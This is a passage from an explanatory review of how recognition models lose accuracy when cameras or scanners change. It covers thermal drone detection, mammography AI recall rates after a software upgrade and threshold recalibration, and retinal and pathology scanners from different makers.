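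Bhattacharya and colleagues kept the full resolution in their own tests. Three YOLO models scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on InfraTec images, while similar models scored between 0.64 and 0.82 on FLIR images, both at 50% overlap. But they had left out the hardest images, and they added some harbour images to the InfraTec test set because it had few campus images. They suggest that the added harbour images may explain the better scores.

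The cameras also moved differently. The person holding the FLIR followed the drone, which kept it near the centre of the frame while the background changed. The InfraTec could turn left and right on its tripod but not tilt, so drones drifted towards the top and bottom of its frames. On the campus, its power supply kept it in one spot, and the images were so alike that the Hamburg team labelled only some of them.

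The InfraTec's 2,446 images come from one viewpoint with the same background, so they amount to far fewer independent trials, which weakens the test considerably. If a model has trouble with one feature of that background, it may fail on hundreds of frames. The two cameras' images also differ in how many drones they show. About half of the FLIR's campus images show two or three, compared with 22% of the InfraTec's, and 18% of the InfraTec's show none.

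The apparent gain of 0.065 comes from comparing scores on these two unequal tests, so it is weak evidence about the detectors. The mismatch figures avoid this problem, but they reflect every difference between the two sets of training images, including viewpoint, lens and processing as well as detector. Lenhard and colleagues call the comparison more controlled than others but "not fully matched".

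### Why the losses were unequal

Part of the asymmetry comes from the test images. Lenhard and colleagues tested two further models, one trained on the CST Anti-UAV videos and one on LRDDv3, a dataset recorded in flight by a drone's own thermal camera. Both scored higher on the FLIR images than on the InfraTec images, with 0.751 against 0.543 for the CST model and 0.764 against 0.619 for the LRDDv3 model. Only the model trained on InfraTec images alone did better on the InfraTec images.

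The score of 0.625 is also a poor estimate of what a model can achieve with the FLIR. Two models that had never seen a FLIR image from Hamburg beat the one trained on them, perhaps because a single harbour with one type of drone offers little variety. On FLIR images, the InfraTec model was only 0.011 behind the FLIR model but 0.150 behind the LRDDv3 model. The small gap between the InfraTec and FLIR models is therefore partly due to the weakness of the FLIR model. With more varied training data, the measured loss from moving to the FLIR might be much larger.

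Neither the amount of training data nor the size of the drones explains why the FLIR model did so badly on InfraTec images. It had slightly more training images than the InfraTec model, and its training drones were closer in size to those in the InfraTec test. At the model's input, drones were typically about 23 pixels across in the FLIR training images, 28 in the InfraTec training images and 15 in the InfraTec test images. Differences in contrast, noise, sharpness or background may be responsible, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

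In the driving simulation described earlier, moving to finer pixels was safer than moving to coarser ones, so the Hamburg result does not show that moving to a higher-resolution camera is usually the harmful direction. The two results do not really conflict, because the Hamburg images reached the model at the same width.

Researchers could compare the two cameras more closely by matching their frames by time, cropping them to the area both show, and rescaling them so the drones appear the same size. They could then count the individual drones that each model finds through one camera but misses through the other.

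### Training on both cameras

An operator who expects to use both cameras might train one model on all the images. This raised mAP@25 from 0.625 to 0.692 on the FLIR but lowered it from 0.690 to 0.619 on the InfraTec, even though the training set had doubled. The loss may not matter much in practice, because the combined model had the best score of the three on both cameras when results were averaged over overlaps of 50% to 95%. On the InfraTec, it scored 0.404, against 0.387 for the model trained on InfraTec images alone. A difference of 0.07 could also be partly due to chance, since each model was trained only once and the test set is so repetitive.

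Becker, Grosselfinger and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB studied the same choice with vehicles in *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025). They trained YOLOv9 models on five public infrared datasets, separately and in combination. Two of the datasets, FLIR and M3FD, show vehicles from the ground. This FLIR dataset consists of driving images and is unrelated to the Hamburg recordings. The scores below require 50% overlap.

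| Training images | Tested on FLIR driving images | Tested on M3FD |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR driving images | 0.771 | 0.706 |
| M3FD | 0.538 | 0.863 |
| Both | 0.783 | 0.862 |
| All five datasets | 0.759 | 0.850 |

Transfer was asymmetric here as well, with a mismatch of 0.157 on M3FD and 0.233 on FLIR. The FLIR set has about four times as many training images, which may help explain why its model transferred better.

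Combining the datasets lowered scores by at most 0.013 on these two tests, much less than the ten points that Karam and colleagues' small model lost on one dataset. The test score for the smallest training set, 1,013 images taken from a drone, rose from 0.924 to 0.963 when the researchers added two other aerial sets.

Pooling datasets did not always improve results on an unfamiliar dataset, however. On MCNet, which none of the models had trained on, the model trained on all five datasets scored 0.831, while the one trained on M3FD alone scored 0.845. On the stricter metric, which averages over several overlap thresholds, the pooled model scored higher, 0.681 to 0.626.

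Viewpoint mattered far more than any of this. A model trained on FLIR's street-level images scored 0.010 on DroneVehicle, a set of vehicle images taken from above, and a model trained on DroneVehicle scored 0.009 on FLIR. These low scores can't be attributed to the cameras, because cars look different from above. A test of a change in sensor should therefore keep the mounting position the same.

### The same threshold on both cameras

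At an operating threshold of 0.25, the model trained on data from both Hamburg cameras missed 75% of the drones in the FLIR test and 85% in the InfraTec test. Only 0.3% of its boxes in the FLIR test and 1.9% in the InfraTec test were false alarms.

The model had detected some of those drones. To reach an AP of 0.692 on the FLIR, it must have drawn boxes around at least about 69% of the drones, and many of these boxes must have scored below 0.25. A lower threshold would recover them but cause more false alarms.

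Changing the camera without adjusting the threshold can make a model miss many more drones. The CST model missed 60% of drones in the FLIR images and 93% in the InfraTec images. Recalibrating the threshold might recover some of the difference, but not all of it, because mAP also fell from 0.751 to 0.543.

### A drone lost after a change in contrast

Even with one camera, a change in processing can make a model lose an object. Lenhard and colleagues show consecutive frames from the Hamburg FLIR in which the model detects a drone, then stops detecting it after the contrast of the whole image shifts abruptly. The drone is still visible in the later frames. The researchers attribute the shift to automatic gain control (AGC) based on how the images look, since they had no record of the camera's settings.

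A hot object entering the view, like the mug in Richards's kitchen image, could have this effect. Suppose a drone has a raw value of 8,000 against sky at 7,800, and the frame runs from 7,000 to 9,000. Spreading 256 grey levels evenly over that range puts about 26 levels between drone and sky. If a chimney at 15,000 then enters the view, the range becomes four times as wide, leaving only about 6 levels between them.

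The visible-light camera lost the parked car because its shorter exposure let the detector collect less light. AGC acts after the detector, so the raw signal still holds the drone's full contrast, and a model that received this signal would not have to be affected by the change. The harm comes mostly from mismatch, although rounding to 6 levels also removes some detail.

One sequence is not enough to estimate how often such misses occur. Bhattacharya and colleagues noticed that all their models sometimes lost track of a drone when the confidence score dropped suddenly, but they did not trace the cause. An operator could measure the effect by recording raw data, applying both fixed and automatic gain to the same frames, and counting the drones found only with fixed gain.

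### Undocumented processing in public datasets

Engineers training a model for a new thermal camera often start with public data, and they may not know how the original camera affected the images. Lenhard and colleagues examined nine public sets of thermal drone images and found the camera's infrared band documented in only five. They had to infer the band for the other four from how the images looked.

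Nearly all the datasets showed signs of automatic gain control (AGC). Most do not document the range and curve the camera used to reduce its 12- to 16-bit signal to 8 bits, and without them nobody can reconstruct the original signal. Some cameras also sharpened the image or raised its contrast by different amounts in different places, so one pixel can be brighter than another elsewhere in the image without showing a warmer object.

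LRDDv3 images show temperature in false colours. Models trained on greyscale images scored below 0.1 on them, yet a model trained on LRDDv3 did well on the greyscale Hamburg images. Colour may partly explain this, but LRDDv3 also shows drones from the air rather than from the ground.

Datasets also differ in how the video was recorded. Some thermal cameras deliver fewer than 9 frames a second because of export restrictions, and CST repeats frames to produce video at 25 frames a second. With a 9-frame camera, almost two-thirds of the frames could be copies, so a dataset can be less varied than its frame count suggests. Several datasets also have text or aiming marks burned into the picture. On CST, a model mistook isolated characters for drones and shifted its bounding boxes when text touched the target.

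The labels vary too. CST's boxes fit tightly around the drone's body, Hamburg's include the arms and blurred propellers, and LRDDv3's are looser. This probably helps explain why the LRDDv3 model led on the FLIR images at 25% overlap but fell behind the FLIR model, 0.371 to 0.447, when the boxes had to fit closely. If a new camera's images were also labelled by a new team, some of that loss would look like an effect of the camera.

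In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) measured how much processed thermal images can differ in brightness. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, here the average number of grey levels by which one brightness distribution must shift to match another. Two collections of real thermal images were 18.8 levels apart, nearly two-thirds of the 29.9 levels between one of those collections and a set of computer-generated thermal images.

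The real images also had comb-shaped brightness distributions, in which some grey levels were common and their neighbours rare. Automatic gain control (AGC) produces this pattern when it stretches a narrow range of values over the whole scale. Liiv and colleagues argue that such differences make it harder to use a model trained on one sensor with another. That is plausible, but each collection combined several datasets, which differed in scenes as well as cameras.

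Their own results suggest that a good model can detect drones accurately despite differences between datasets. RF-DETR-L, a transformer model already trained on everyday photos, scored 0.972 at 50% overlap after further training on only 100 real thermal images, most of them from different datasets than the test images. A large YOLOv13 model scored 0.834 under similar conditions. The test images were easier than those from Hamburg's campus, because the researchers had discarded badly degraded frames and the typical drone was about 43 pixels long. Even so, the result qualifies the conclusion of Lenhard and colleagues that training data matter more than the choice of model, since they compared only two generations of YOLO, all trained from scratch.

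### Working from temperature instead of brightness

Becker and colleagues tried to remove camera differences by applying the same contrast adjustment to every dataset. They tested three common methods, and the results barely changed. The M3FD model's score on FLIR images, for example, was 0.538 without adjustment and between 0.514 and 0.559 with it. A later adjustment cannot restore any part of the signal that the camera has already discarded or distorted.

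Thermal Chameleon, the adaptive tone-mapping system from Lee and colleagues, starts with raw 14-bit values from a radiometric camera and converts them to temperatures using that camera's calibration constants. If the calibration is accurate, an object at 20 °C has the same value whichever camera recorded it.

The system next turns each temperature, T, into several brightness values, g, using

g = 127.5 + 127.5 sin(πT / D)

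Each version of the image has its own D, drawn at random between 4.5 and 45 °C. With a D of 4.5 °C, a temperature difference of a tenth of a degree can change the brightness by up to 9 levels, but the brightness pattern repeats every 9 °C, so objects at quite different temperatures can look alike. The pattern repeats only every 90 °C when D is 45 °C, but small differences are fainter. A small network weights the versions and combines them into one three-channel image, and training adjusts the weights to suit the recognition task.

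Lee and colleagues trained three object-detection models on FLIR driving images, then tested them on FLIR images and on a Korean dataset without retraining. The table shows mAP, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two of the models.

| Model and tone mapping | FLIR driving images | Korean images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX, Fieldscale (local rescaling) | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| YOLOX, Thermal Chameleon | 56.0 | 48.3 |
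| Sparse R-CNN, coldest-to-hottest scaling | 37.9 | 34.9 |
| Sparse R-CNN, histogram equalization | 39.1 | 10.7 |
| Sparse R-CNN, Thermal Chameleon | 45.7 | 39.5 |

For Sparse R-CNN, histogram equalization was the best conventional method on the familiar images but nearly useless on the Korean ones. Simple scaling from coldest to hottest did slightly worse on the familiar images but still worked well on the Korean ones. A team that tests tone mapping methods only on its old camera could therefore choose one that fails on its next camera.

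Thermal Chameleon avoided that failure, although its advantage with the stronger YOLOX model was only one or two points. It also needs separate training for each task and model, and its largest version took 31 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor just to compute the brightness versions. Its need for temperature data is harder to meet, because the Hamburg images are 8-bit JPEG files that no one can now convert to temperatures. Saving the raw values and calibration constants from the current camera would help an operator who may later switch to another.

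## Mammography machines and a software upgrade that tripled recalls

A mammography machine flattens the breast, sends X-rays through it onto a detector, and turns the raw image into a picture for doctors to read. The manufacturer can alter that picture with a software upgrade. In one Scottish screening programme, the same recognition model flagged about three times as many women after such an upgrade as before it. Most sensor changes replace several parts at once, and few operators know afterwards how many objects the model misses. Here only the machines' software changed, the time of each machine's upgrade was known, and the programme had a record of which women turned out to have cancer.

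In screening, the recall rate is the share of women called back for further tests. Earlier sections used "recall" to mean the share of real cases found, which doctors call sensitivity. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the test does not flag.

### A preset threshold in Scotland

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial model called Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 women who attended routine screening in the Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. The images came from five machines of one type, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia gives each woman's four images a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the operating threshold at 0.1117. Kheiron had calibrated Mia for several kinds of machine, including an older Hologic model, but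 had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

The programme's human readers, who worked in pairs with a third to settle disagreements, had recalled 5.0% of the women. Mia alone would have recalled 47.7% at its preset threshold. The researchers then set aside some of the data to choose a new threshold. Among the other 45,444 women, Mia would have recalled 48.3% at the preset threshold.

Threshold recalibration needs scores from the new machines and the true outcome for each woman. Kheiron received data on 16,204 screening visits and chose the threshold that brought sensitivity and specificity as close to equal as possible, which was 0.2938. When the researchers applied it month by month, they saw the recall rate jump partway through four machines' records, though not all on the same date. Technical data saved with the images showed that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade from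 version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The staggered upgrade dates make other explanations unlikely. One machine received the upgrade around September 2016 and three others between February and May 2019, while the fifth kept the old software. A change in the women attending is unlikely to have coincided with the upgrade on each machine. The human readers' results stayed about the same, so monitoring their performance would not have revealed the problem.

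Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The table shows the effect on the 45,444 women, 303 of whom had cancers found by routine screening.

| | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 (98.3%) |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 (91.4%) |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |

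The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls and missed 21 more cancers. They would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found only between screening rounds. The 13.0% recall rate is still above the UK's 9% limit, but that limit applies to the joint decision of two readers, and Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside a person.

Separate thresholds made the recall rates nearly equal. The rate was 12.9% on the machine with the early upgrade, whose images came mostly from version 1.8, and 12.8% on one that ran version 1.7 until early 2019. It is less clear whether the upgrade also made some cancers harder for Mia to tell from healthy tissue. Mia found 26 of 31 cancers on the first machine and 88 of 94 on the second, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

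### What the upgrade changed

De Vries and colleagues mention only "several enhancements that may affect image characteristics". In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) describe a change in sharpness hardly visible to the eye. They link the rise in recalls, which they put at about fourfold, to a different software version, 1.10.0.412. According to Hologic's release notes, that version raised the X-ray dose for thinner breasts and offered options to reduce a white line at the edge of the breast and to mask implants.

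The two accounts disagree on the software version, so the change responsible remains uncertain. A "software upgrade" can include both new sharpening and a higher dose. Sharpening alters only the finished picture, but a higher dose also changes the noise in the raw image because more X-rays reach the detector.

Such differences are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 UK mammography systems and found up to seven software versions in use on a single model of machine. Siemens machines ran at between 80% and 150% of the standard dose, at the request of the screening units. A hospital that checks only whether a recognition model supports its machine's make and model therefore does not know much about the images the recognition model will receive. Staff also cannot always reverse an upgrade that turns out badly.

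### How a small shift triples the false alarms

Suppose healthy women's scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags the top 5% of them. If an upgrade adds 0.6 to every score, it flags every healthy woman whose old score was above 1.045. That group is 14.8% of healthy women, so a shift of 0.6 standard deviations nearly triples the false alarms.

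The shift has such a large effect because the threshold sits in the thin tail of the curve, where the number of women rises steeply towards the middle. By the same calculation, a rise in recalls from 10% to 30% in Grampian would correspond to a shift of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that the cancer scores follow a bell curve of the same width as the healthy scores, with a mean of 2.3. If the upgrade moves both sets of scores by the same amount, the results are as follows.

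| | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 496 | 60 of 80 | 0.95 |
| All scores rise by 0.6 | 1,469 | 72 of 80 | 0.95 |
| All scores rise by 0.6, and so does the threshold | 496 | 60 of 80 | 0.95 |
| All scores fall by 0.6 | 123 | 42 of 80 | 0.95 |

The last column is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, the most common measure for medical models. The curve plots the share of cancers flagged against the share of healthy women flagged as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding 0.6 to everyone's score changes none of these comparisons, so the AUC stays the same even though the number of alarms triples.

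Average precision has the same limitation. Testing on a mix of images from before and after the upgrade barely helps. If half the women came from each period, the AUC in this example would be 0.94 instead of 0.95. Mia's AUC in Grampian was 0.95 across both software versions, even though the preset threshold would have recalled nearly half the women.

A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise. The model in the last row misses 18 more cancers than before, but the clinic sees only a three-quarters drop in false alarms, which looks like an improvement.

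*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar AUCs but different alarm rates on two manufacturers' machines. The researchers ran a model called Transpara on 17,777 mammograms, measured an AUC of 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on Hologic machines, and concluded that its accuracy did not depend on the manufacturer. Yet at one fixed threshold, the model flagged 13.6% of healthy women and found 90.1% of cancers on the Siemens machines, compared with 10.3% and 81.8% on the Hologic machines. The Hologic group had only 33 cancers, so chance could explain the gap in cancers found, but not the gap in false alarms among thousands of healthy women. The two kinds of machine screened different women, so some of the gap in false alarms may not be due to the equipment.

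Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including those that would recall most of the population, which no programme would use.

### Three machines in St. Gallen

A Swiss screening programme had the opposite problem to Grampian's, with scores that were too low on one type of machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial model that gives scores up to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. The median score across healthy and cancerous cases was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines. Adjusting for the women's age, breast density and medical history did not remove the difference.

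The researchers chose each threshold using the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The best single threshold for all three machines was 23. They then chose a separate threshold for each machine.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged, shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Cancers found, shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
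| Women flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Cancers found, own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Cancers found by radiologists | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Overall, separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, or by about 1,300 women, and the model found 111 of 130 cancers instead of 109. On the Philips machines, the model still did worse than the radiologists. Lowering the threshold there allowed it to find 4 of the 12 cancers it had missed, but it still missed 8 of 35. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using a model on some machines.

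This verdict depends on only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Part of the shortfall also comes from how the researchers chose the threshold. Using the Youden index, they chose one that flagged fewer women on the Philips machines than on the others. A threshold below 16 might have found more of the cancers but caused more false alarms. On the other hand, the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which tends to inflate the results for every machine.

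Radiologists found 33 of the 35 cancers on the Philips images. That proportion is probably too high, because the total leaves out cancers that had not yet been diagnosed, but it suggests that the images contained most of the needed information. The model's maker had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so a mismatch with the training images is a more likely cause than information loss, and retraining might help.

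Score differences between machines can also mislead radiologists. The median score for screen-detected cancers was 75 on the Siemens machines and 28 on the Philips machines. A radiologist who has learned from Siemens images that cancers usually score above 50 might dismiss a typical cancer on a Philips image.

### Google's model in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's model in the background on 9,266 new cases at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set the model's thresholds using images from around 2016, and within about two weeks it was clear that the thresholds were too low.

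| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's recall rate, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Model's recall rate, after recalibration | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUC, measured for each breast, was 0.98 on both the older and the new images, so here too the problem could not be detected from the AUC.

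New equipment was probably part of the cause. In a larger set of older images, mostly from 2015 and 2016, the same model had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. If the London services had since replaced most of their older machines with the newer type, the switch alone could explain much of the excess recalls.

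But the study does not isolate the effect of the equipment. Kelly and colleagues note that the mix of cases also changed over the eight years, as did how readily human readers recalled women. The figures for the two Hologic machines also come from different women. The drop after recalibration does not reflect the new threshold alone, because the later weeks included a higher share of cancers.

The comparison with Grampian strengthens the evidence that the equipment caused the excess recalls. Two companies had developed their models separately, and both models recalled too many women on the Selenia Dimensions, so a quirk of one model would not explain the excess.

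### A large study that found no problem

The main contrary evidence comes from a study of Mia, the same product that failed in Grampian. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) tested Mia on 275,900 mammograms taken between 2009 and 2019 at three centres in England and one in Hungary, each using a different maker's machines. They simulated replacing the second human reader with Mia and found that recall rates and cancer detection were about as good as before, or better, at every centre.

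That result is weaker evidence about Mia's scores than it seems, because whenever Mia disagreed with the first reader, the simulation used the decision that people had made at the time. If an upgrade had doubled Mia's false alarms, most of them would have gone to a human for a final decision and been dismissed. They would still have added work, and the share of cases needing a further opinion did rise from 3.3% to 12.3%.

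The results for Mia on its own are more informative, and they were also steady across three makers. Mia wrongly flagged 10.1% of healthy women on Siemens machines, 10.4% on GE and 10.8% on Hologic. In Hungary, where the machines came from IMS Giotto, the figure was only 3.9%. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to region, but because each centre used only one maker, nobody can separate the effect of the region from that of the machine.

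On Hologic machines, Mia wrongly flagged 10.8% of healthy women in Leeds and 47.9% in Grampian. The threshold can't explain the gap, because de Vries and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Leeds study as the source of their threshold. The involvement of Kheiron employees doesn't explain it either, because they took part in both studies, though they made up a larger share of the team in Leeds, where the result was favourable.

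The most likely explanation is that a manufacturer's name doesn't capture differences in model and software between its machines. Mia's training had covered all four makers in the larger study, and its thresholds may have suited the machines and software at those centres. The Grampian machines were a newer Hologic model on which nobody had checked the threshold. A software upgrade to those machines then shifted the scores again, and it affected Mia more than the choice among three manufacturers did.

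Averages over a long period can also hide a jump. If a model flagged 10% of women at a centre for nine years and 30% in the tenth, the ten-year average would be 12%. In Grampian, the researchers found the jump only because they plotted the recall rate by month and by machine.

### When a new threshold is not enough

Recalibration works only if the model still ranks cases correctly. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) trained models to pick out the quarter of women with the densest breasts, a simpler task than finding cancer. A model trained only on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. It ranked the women in the GE images almost at random, so changing the threshold would not make it accurate on them.

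A model trained only on GE images did equally well on GE images, with an AUC of 0.97, but reached only 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two makers. Chance differences in training were far too small to explain this drop, since five more models trained on separate sets of Hologic images differed by less than 0.01. The model trained on images from all three makers did best overall. These were small models, each trained on images from about 2,200 women, and commercial products with far more varied training data should perform better across makers.

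A clinic therefore still needs an AUC for each machine, to check whether the model ranks women with cancer above healthy women as well as it did before. It also needs the share of women flagged at the current threshold, to check whether the scores have shifted, and it can measure this much sooner. Among 500 healthy women, a threshold that flags 5% will flag about 25, give or take 5 by chance. After the shift in the worked example, it would flag about 74. In the few days or weeks it takes to screen that many women, the clinic would see only about four with cancer, far too few to measure sensitivity.

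Kelly and colleagues used the quick measure, recall rate, to choose a threshold. They wanted the model to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader, and came close at one service but not at the other. This method works only if scores for women with cancer have shifted along with those for healthy women. If the new images have instead made cancers harder to recognise, matching the old recall rate won't reveal that the model misses more of them.

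Checking cancer detection as well takes far more data. Kheiron based its two final thresholds for Grampian on 118 and 97 cancers. The 97 included 35 extra cases that the researchers had to supply because so few women with cancer had attended since the upgrade. De Vries and colleagues doubt that many centres could gather enough data, or have the expertise, to do this themselves.

A clinic that stored its raw images could test a software upgrade before it affected any new patient. It could process the same old exposures with both versions of the software, run the model on each pair, and measure how much the scores change. The test could include every past cancer on file. It would detect a change in sharpening or contrast, but not a change in dose, which alters the exposure itself. Few clinics could do this today because, as Mackenzie and colleagues point out, they rarely keep the raw images.

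## Retinal and microscope-slide scanners from different makers

Resetting the threshold solved most of the problem in Grampian, but a model that misreads a new scanner's images needs retraining. Collecting thousands of new diagnoses for each scanner would be slow and expensive. In 2018, researchers from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London tried a cheaper approach. They built their model in two parts so that they would need to retrain only the first part for a new scanner.

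### Retraining only the first network

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional scan of the retina. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, trained two networks to recommend how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. The first network turns the scan into a tissue map, which gives each point one of 15 labels for anatomy, signs of disease or image faults. The second takes only this map as input and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation.

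To train the first network, eye doctors outlined the tissues by hand in about three slices from each of 877 scans. The second network learned from the maps of 14,884 scans, each labeled with the correct referral. All these scans came from one type of Topcon scanner. The researchers then tried scans from two other makers, Heidelberg Engineering and Zeiss.

| Scanner and system | Test cases | Wrong referrals |
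|---|---|---|
| Topcon, original system | 997 | 55 (5.5%) |
| Heidelberg, original system | 116 | 54 (46.6%) |
| Heidelberg, first network retrained | 116 | 4 (3.4%) |
| Zeiss, original system | 61 | 10 (16.4%) |
| Zeiss, first network retrained | 61 | 6 (9.8%) |

On the Heidelberg scans, the first network wrongly detected extra layers in the retina because its appearance was unfamiliar. The team outlined tissues in 527 slices from 152 other Heidelberg scans and retrained the first network on the old and new scans together. They left the second network unchanged and needed no new referral labels.

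Mismatch therefore caused nearly all the harm on the Heidelberg scanner. The result doesn't show that this scanner is better than Topcon's, because the two test sets contained different patients. With only 116 patients, the true error rate after retraining could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. The Zeiss result is weaker still, since it rests on six newly labelled scans and a difference of four errors.

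If the researchers had combined the results for Topcon and Heidelberg patients, the error rate before retraining would have been 9.8%. That would have looked like a modest drop in accuracy, even though the model failed on nearly half of the patients scanned with one of the devices.

### What the tissue map can and cannot carry

The split works because the second network learned about disease rather than scanners. If the first network labels a pocket of fluid the same way on both scanners, the second receives the same input, and what it learned from 14,884 cases still applies. Adapting the first network requires only people who can recognise tissues in the new images, so there is no need to wait for patients' outcomes.

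De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral. Its error rate on the Topcon scans was also 5.5%, so splitting the task in two did not improve accuracy on the original scanner. Adapting a single network to a new scanner would require scans with known referrals, though it might need far fewer than 14,884.

The approach would fail if a new scanner blurred a thin layer that doctors need to see. The first network's estimate of the layer's position would be unreliable, and the second network would process it as if it were accurate. A better scanner could reveal a structure that none of the 15 labels covers. The map would omit that structure, so the hospital would gain nothing from the improvement until someone added a label and retrained both networks.

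Each point on the map also has only one label, so the map cannot record texture or the degree of inflammation. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that richer maps may matter for conditions such as glaucoma. Retraining the first network carries a subtler risk, because the second network learned from maps that contained the first network's usual mistakes, and the retrained network might make different ones.

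The system used five separately trained copies of the first network, and their maps of the Heidelberg scans differed strongly, a warning sign that could be detected without labels. After retraining, the maps agreed on most structures. A hospital could check for such disagreement after changing a scanner, although all five networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Rescanning the same glass slide

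Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides, which many hospitals now scan into large digital images. These slides are close to ideal for paired recording because a laboratory can put the same slide through five scanners. Every image then shows the same cells with the same stain, so one diagnosis applies to all of them. Paired recording is harder with eyes, which move and change between visits, and with mammograms, where a second image exposes the patient to more X-rays.

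The pairing still isn't perfect, because software has to align the images and each scanner focuses separately. Rescanning a finished slide also does not test differences in how hospital laboratories cut and stain the tissue, as Hou and Huang (2026) point out in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*.

Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained models to find dividing cells in images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, was 0.683 for models trained on the same scanner as the test images and 0.325 for models trained on one other scanner. Some of this drop could come from differences in the tissue, because the scanners had not imaged the same tumours.

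Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) built *SCORPION*, a dataset from the Korean company Lunit, by scanning 48 slides on five scanners from four makers. They cut out ten matching regions from each slide, which gave 480 tissue samples. Each sample was imaged on all five scanners, for a total of 2,400 aligned images.

When the researchers plotted the colours of all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that they looked alike. When they compared each image with one of the same tissue from a reference scanner, most of the scanners separated clearly. Large variation between tissue samples can hide a consistent difference between devices.

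### Measuring agreement between scanners

Ryu and colleagues trained a model to mark each pixel as cancer, the tissue around the cancer, or background. To compare its output for two scanners, they used the Dice score, which for two marked areas A and B is

Dice = 2 × (area marked in both) / (area of A + area of B)

The score is 100% if the two areas coincide and 0% if they don't overlap. Five scanners make ten pairs, and the researchers report the average and lowest scores. The lowest score matters to patients whose hospital uses one of the scanners in that pair.

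To improve agreement, they altered the colours of training images and added a penalty whenever the model marked an image and its altered copy differently. Cidon and colleagues had used much the same idea for phones. The table gives Dice scores in percent, and the last column shows accuracy on separate images that people had labelled.

| Training method | Average agreement | Worst pair of scanners | Accuracy |
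|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 84.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Random colour changes | 86.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Random colour changes and penalty | 89.6 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Colours borrowed from other images, and penalty | 90.3 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

The best method raised agreement for the worst pair by almost ten points without using any SCORPION images in training. The labelled training images came from only two of the five scanners, so the method also helped with scanners that were absent from the training data.

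A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it marks every pixel as background. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the model began to give trivial but consistent answers, and its accuracy fell. The accuracy figures come only from the two training scanners, so they don't show how accurate the model was on the other three.

### Large pretrained pathology models

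Most new pathology software builds on a foundation model, a large encoder that a company or university has trained on many thousands of slides. Developers usually leave the encoder unchanged and train a small model on its embeddings for each task. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) reports that, despite their large training sets, none of the 20 encoders it tested was fully robust to differences between scanners and between laboratories.

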